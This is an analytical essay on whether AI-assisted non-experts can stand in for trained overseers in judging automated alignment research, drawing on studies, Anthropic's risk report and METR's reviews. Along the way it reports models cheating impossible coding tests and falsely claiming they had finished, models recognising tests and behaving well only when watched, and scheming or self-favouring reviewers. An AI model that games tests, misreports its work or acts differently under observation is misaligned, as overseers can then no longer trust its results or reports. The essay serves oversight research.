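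"None" is a little misleading, because Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, after Claude Fable 5.1 began doing it acceptably most of the time. Removing tasks that models can do makes the remaining set look hard. Two Claude models also matched a contractor in analysing a data centre. Some of the failures, such as a cluttered graphic, concern house style and have little to do with research expertise. But Hong and colleagues found, as the alignment experiments also suggest, that the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that called for judgement.

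### An adviser that prefers its own work

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A trained reader can overrule that preference, but an AI-assisted non-expert may have no other basis for judging the work.

Suppose a company has 100 pairs of research reports, with one report in each pair written by a person and the other by an AI system, and experts would prefer the human report in 60 pairs. An assistant that always prefers the AI system's report agrees with the experts in only 40 pairs. A non-expert who follows its advice would do worse than someone choosing by coin toss, who would agree with the experts in about 50. Asking ten copies of the assistant wouldn't help, since they would all share the preference.

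GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows how this might happen with a single report. A model that mistakes the result of its own faulty set-up for a discovery may make the same mistake when a non-expert asks it to review the report. The review would then not help the non-expert find the error, even without any intent to deceive.

*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability doesn't reduce a model's preference for its own output and can increase it. To reduce this bias, overseers could take advice from another company's model and hide from it who wrote what. That should help if the bias depends on recognising the author or a particular style. It would help less if models from different companies have similar ideas of what good research looks like, which seems likely because they learn from much of the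 same text.

This weakens one hope about assisted non-experts, that the assistant can supply the expertise they lack. The more similar an assistant is to the system whose work it reviews, the less independent its advice. In Anthropic's August experiment the two were the same model, but the researchers could also check it against hidden benchmarks, which a non-expert judging a research plan doesn't have.

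### How much taste is needed

The two Anthropic experiments give some reason to think that research taste matters less than people assume. Wen and colleagues found that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic's summary suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste, since agents can try ideas that an experienced researcher would have dismissed.

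In August, Chen and colleagues tested this more directly. They started 30 runs from the experienced researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. The April agents had improved much faster when each began from a different suggestion, such as trying tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. But those suggestions were deliberately vague, and a non-expert could probably have written them with an assistant's help.

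All of this concerns judgement about methods, on problems where a score soon shows which method is best. No leaderboard ranks choices about which problem to work on or what would count as progress, and at $22 an hour a company can afford a lot of research into the wrong question. Wen and colleagues think the judgement needed for these choices is becoming the scarce input, above all in designing tests that agents can improve on without gaming them.

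Leike, who co-wrote the April study, replies that such decisions take little of researchers' time. That seems plausible, and it matters for a company short of trained overseers. If a researcher spends two hours of a 40-hour week choosing directions and agents take over the other 38, they could direct up to 20 times as many projects. The real figure would be lower because someone has to check what the agents produce.

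But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to how much training it needs. A surgeon may decide in ten minutes whether to operate, and patients still want a surgeon to decide. Leike's reply is therefore a good argument that a few trained overseers could direct a lot of automated research, but it gives no reason to think that untrained people could choose the directions.

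## Judging whether a body of research shows a model is safe

No benchmark can replace the last part of an overseer's job, which is to assess whether a model is safe overall. A company can test a model's mathematical ability by giving it problems to solve, but it would be too dangerous to test a powerful model by letting it act where it could cause a disaster. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They test whether the model is honest in invented situations, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, and study "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately given a flaw. Someone then has to judge what this evidence implies about the model the company wants to use.

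Bowkis and colleagues argue that this decision could go badly wrong even if every AI agent involved is trying to help. They worry about research that looks convincing and survives extensive checking but supports the wrong verdict. They set aside sabotage by the agents. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, because people would then at least know that they had failed.

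One reason to expect this is that AI systems make mistakes that people don't. Trained reviewers learn what to look for largely from other people's errors, and few people would give a test a file name like "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a less obvious version of this mistake. Models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text, so a test's style might also reveal that it is a test, and a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for that. Training in the field helps less with errors like these, so the gap between trained overseers and non-experts narrows because the trained overseers do worse.

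AI agents already make plenty of errors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they predict that errors will become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify, produce more of it, and learn from human approval what reviewers overlook.

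### Ten favourable papers

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten sound papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming and all assume the same theory of what drives AI behaviour.

Some invented numbers show how far wrong an overseer could go by treating the papers as independent. Suppose an overseer initially puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that a study of a safe model always comes out favourable, while a study of an unsafe one does so half the time. Each favourable paper then halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If the ten papers are independent, the odds fall to

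0.25 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024

which is a chance of about 0.02%, or one in 4,000.

Now suppose that all ten papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the studies come out favourable whether or not the model is safe. The probability that an unsafe model gets ten favourable papers is now

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

so the odds fall only to 0.25 × 0.101 ≈ 0.025, a chance of about 2.5%. The model is 100 times more likely to be unsafe than the overseer who assumed independence believes.

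More papers of the same kind barely help:

| Favourable papers | Chance the model is unsafe, if independent (%) | If all share the assumption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.4 |

After ten papers, about 99% of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. A reviewer who checks every calculation in every paper addresses only the other 1%. One new study that halved the odds without relying on the assumption would reduce the risk to about 1.2%, a larger reduction than 90 more papers that rely on it could achieve.

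The result also depends heavily on the 10% chance that the assumption is false. An overseer who estimates this chance at 1% will put the risk at about 0.3%, and one who estimates it at 30% will put the risk at about 7%. None of the ten papers gives this chance, so someone has to estimate it from knowledge of the field, including which theories have failed before and what critics say about this one.

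An AI assistant can do the arithmetic perfectly and suggest a number. But if it learned from much the same data as the agents that wrote the papers, it may accept the assumption as readily as they did. A trained overseer could also get the number wrong, but has some independent basis for disagreeing.

The papers in a body of research may not be independent evidence. They may share an assumption, the agents that write them may be copies of one model, and their reviewers may have the same biases. Some of these links are easy to find. For example, if two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity, an assistant can point that out to anyone. Other links are unknown, and Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when every pair is independent. New links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training,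 all the research that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

Reading fewer papers doesn't solve the problem. If an agent picks out the most important ones, the overseer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would see only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the summary would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. This could save overseers a lot of reading, but a good score would show only that the new studies agreed with the old ones. If both relied on the same assumption, the risk in the example would still be 2.4%.

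A company wouldn't discover the error quickly from experience either. Suppose it keeps estimating the risk that a model is unsafe at 0.02% when the risk is really 2.5%. It would have to assess about 120 models to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one turn out unsafe, and that one might cause the catastrophe that the assessments were meant to prevent. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents also helps to assess the next. If ten successive assessments each had an independent 2.5% chance of clearing an unsafe model, the chance of at least one such error would be about 22%.

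### Splitting the assessment into parts

A natural response is to divide the assessment into questions that people can answer. Many scalable oversight methods, including debate, do this in some form.

Some of the smaller questions will be easy, such as whether the code ran or whether the test questions were also in the training data. Others will still require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give one example, which is judging how relevant an experiment on a particular model organism is to whether the new model is scheming. Researchers might have trained a small model to lie and shown that a detector catches it. A larger model that learned to lie by itself might do so quite differently, so specialists could reasonably disagree about how much the experiment shows. An overseer's mistake on this question could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment.

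Splitting up the task is still useful if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one. Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment research.

The overseer also has to combine the answers into an overall assessment. In the original version of debate, a claim breaks down into the steps of a deductive argument. The conclusion is true if every step is true, and the argument fails if any step is false. The parts of a safety assessment are instead probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. In the example, all ten papers would pass inspection, but the overseer couldn't tell from the individual verdicts whether to report 0.02% or 2.5%.

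A good opponent in a debate might well point out that the ten papers share an assumption. This would help a non-expert judge a lot, by showing that the papers are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The judge would still have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false. If one debater said 1% and the other said 30%, neither could settle the matter with a quotation.

Engineers who make the safety case for a complex system can record such links in a network that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which others, and use it to calculate an overall probability. Bowkis and colleagues think techniques like this may help. A network would stop an overseer from forgetting a known link, but someone would still have to identify each link and estimate its strength.

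They also consider improving human judgement directly, by choosing and training judges carefully, having agents flag the decisions that matter most, or using structured discussion. They expect this to be insufficient, because even good human judgement has limits. It would still be sensible to try first. If AI-assisted non-experts could replace trained overseers, the first of these steps, choosing and training judges, would be unnecessary.

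### From test scores to string theory

How much of this a non-expert could do depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, people mainly ask whether some metric improved. In normal science, in which he includes mathematics as well as subjects like biology, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. The third kind is conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

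An overall safety assessment draws on numerical results, normal science and conceptual reasoning. A non-expert can read a model's score on an honesty test. Whether the test was well designed is a question for normal science, and an AI assistant can probably help a fair amount with it. Whether good behaviour in tests is strong evidence about a more capable model with real power is at least partly a conceptual question, which is much harder for an assistant to help with because there is so little to check.

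Carlsmith considers it an open question how far AI help can extend people's ability to evaluate research. For example, he thinks it would be hard to use AI to help average workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, evaluate new research in string theory.

String theory is an extreme case because it takes years of mathematical training to follow. A careful outsider could probably learn to follow a typical alignment paper much sooner. But judging a paper takes more than following it. A reader could understand every sentence of the ten papers in the example and still not know that specialists doubted the theory behind them.

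Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation as a whole, and believes people have "a real shot" at doing it safely. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, so he would automate that part first and use the results to get better at judging the rest. AI agents could run huge numbers of experiments on debate and other oversight methods, or on detecting scheming, before anyone had to rely on AI for conceptual work.

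Carlsmith also points out that people can evaluate the system that produces the research as well as the research. They can study how an AI system behaves on tasks they can check, and how well that predicts its behaviour on other tasks. If the system isn't scheming, he thinks such experiments could be extremely powerful, even without much understanding of its internals. But a scheming system may behave well only where it expects people to check.

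Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that good performance will carry over. Suppose researchers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only how models behave in bad tests. Researchers also can't directly measure whether its skill has carried over, because they can't judge the new test.

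The two positions are closer than they look. Carlsmith wants automated researchers to study how skills carry over from one task to another, and Bowkis and colleagues list the same subject among the problems to solve. Both want people to understand this transfer before relying on it. Neither position gives much support to replacing trained overseers, since someone has to judge the early experiments that all later trust would depend on.

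### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Companies already publish overall safety assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the risks from misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. It splits the argument about misalignment into eight claims, several of which have subclaims.

The third claim is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support it:

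| Line of evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

This is the ten-paper problem again, but with four pieces of evidence and with words instead of numbers. Four moderately reassuring judgements can together support a conclusion of "very unlikely" if each could be wrong independently of the others. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the good record of earlier models and the good results of the new ones could both be partly due to models behaving well because they knew they were being tested, and two of the four pieces of evidence would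 fail together.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems and their risks, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, had no other access to its evidence, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

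Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

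So trained reviewers could judge the risk, but could not determine whether the models were aligned. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. In terms of the ten-paper example, they doubted that the report would have been much less favourable if a model had been unsafe.

Both the company and its reviewers concluded that the risk was low. An assisted non-expert who read the public report and accepted its conclusion would have agreed with METR, and an experiment that scored only the verdict would have recorded a perfect match. But the non-expert would also need to know whether the verdict depended on the model's limited abilities, in which case it would no longer hold once a more capable model arrived, or on good alignment training, in which case it might still hold. They also couldn't have learned from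 the public report alone what METR learned about the monitoring, however good their assistant was.

METR has had similar doubts about other assessments. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence about a model already in use, but it isn't available for deciding whether to release one. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

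More access to evidence doesn't necessarily make the judgement easy. In November, METR published two documents based on a much larger body of private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations knew the subject and had seen the data, but were still very uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

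A body of research may also contain more evidence than anyone can read. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a summary of research on AI agents, describes Greenblatt and colleagues' investigation of a hack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The material included about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the investigators had AI agents help analyse it. Those agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Important findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The investigators noticed that something was missing, but a non-expert with the same agents and incomplete data might well have accepted a tidy and mistaken account.

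Anthropic's risk report assesses Claude models for misalignment and includes a review of that assessment by Claude. Such a review may well find real mistakes, but as evidence that Claude is safe it has the same weakness as the ten papers, because a misaligned model would have a reason to write a favourable review. An assisted non-expert who relied on Claude to interpret the report would have the same problem with everything Claude told them about it.

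### Testing the claim directly

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that could show how well assisted non-experts handle such judgements, although their paper doesn't report running any. One would apply sandwiching to fuzzy tasks that specialists can judge well and other people can't, and compare several kinds of help. Recchia's and Carro's teams ran fairly similar experiments, but they used single questions with agreed answers. Bowkis and colleagues also want tasks in which many pieces of evidence depend on one another.

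An experiment like this could strongly support replacing trained overseers on the tasks it covers, but it can't cover judgements that specialists themselves get wrong.

Another approach uses research completed after the assistant's training data ends. Suppose the data ends in June and a team finished an alignment project in September. Experimenters could give non-experts and their assistant the team's notes and code from July and see whether they reach the team's result. The answer comes from the research itself rather than an expert's opinion, so experimenters can test trained overseers in the same way and find out how much better they are than the non-experts.

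The supply of such projects is limited and shrinks whenever a newer assistant comes out. Older models make more projects available but are weaker assistants. The method also favours questions that somebody settled within a few months. Those probably do not include whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to models much smarter than people.

In the proposal that comes closest to an overall safety assessment, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this as a way to learn which errors escape detection, but it could also test whether assisted non-experts can replace trained overseers if both groups examined the same collections. Some collections could contain ten otherwise sound papers that share a bad assumption. The experimenters would ask each judge for a probability and see whose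 answer was closer to 2.5% than to 0.02%.

METR's review suggests a useful addition. After the judges give a verdict, the experimenters could change one fact, for example by making the model much more capable, and ask again. A judge who had called the model safe because of its limited abilities should be more worried, while one who had simply accepted the report's conclusion might not be. The experimenters would also need the AI system's own verdict for comparison.

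*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for AI research understand it. An independent expert auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and questions the people who directed and approved it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The people questioned may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must give an adequate answer. If they fail, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until they have fixed the gap in understanding.

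The audits would require only a small number of experts. If a share *p* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, while at a rate of 5% the same chance requires 90 audits. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors always recognise them.

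An assisted non-expert would presumably fail the audits, because the rules forbid help from an assistant. They could pass if the assistant had already taught them enough to answer alone, but by then they would be a trained overseer. The audits therefore can't show whether people who depend on an assistant reach good verdicts. Bodkin and colleagues reject the idea behind the substitution claim more directly, because they consider it meaningless to approve AI-written work without understanding it.

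Passing an audit wouldn't prove that a verdict was right either. Physicists who wrongly believed in the aether could have answered questions about it for 90 minutes. The audits also don't require anyone to explain the causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field already understands, though a safety assessment may depend on such an explanation.

Audits may be most useful for checking whether trained overseers still have the knowledge they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and saved little time on average. If this also happens in alignment research, overseers who leave more and more of the work to AI will gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it well. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and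 development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. An audit could show how well those people understood what they had approved.
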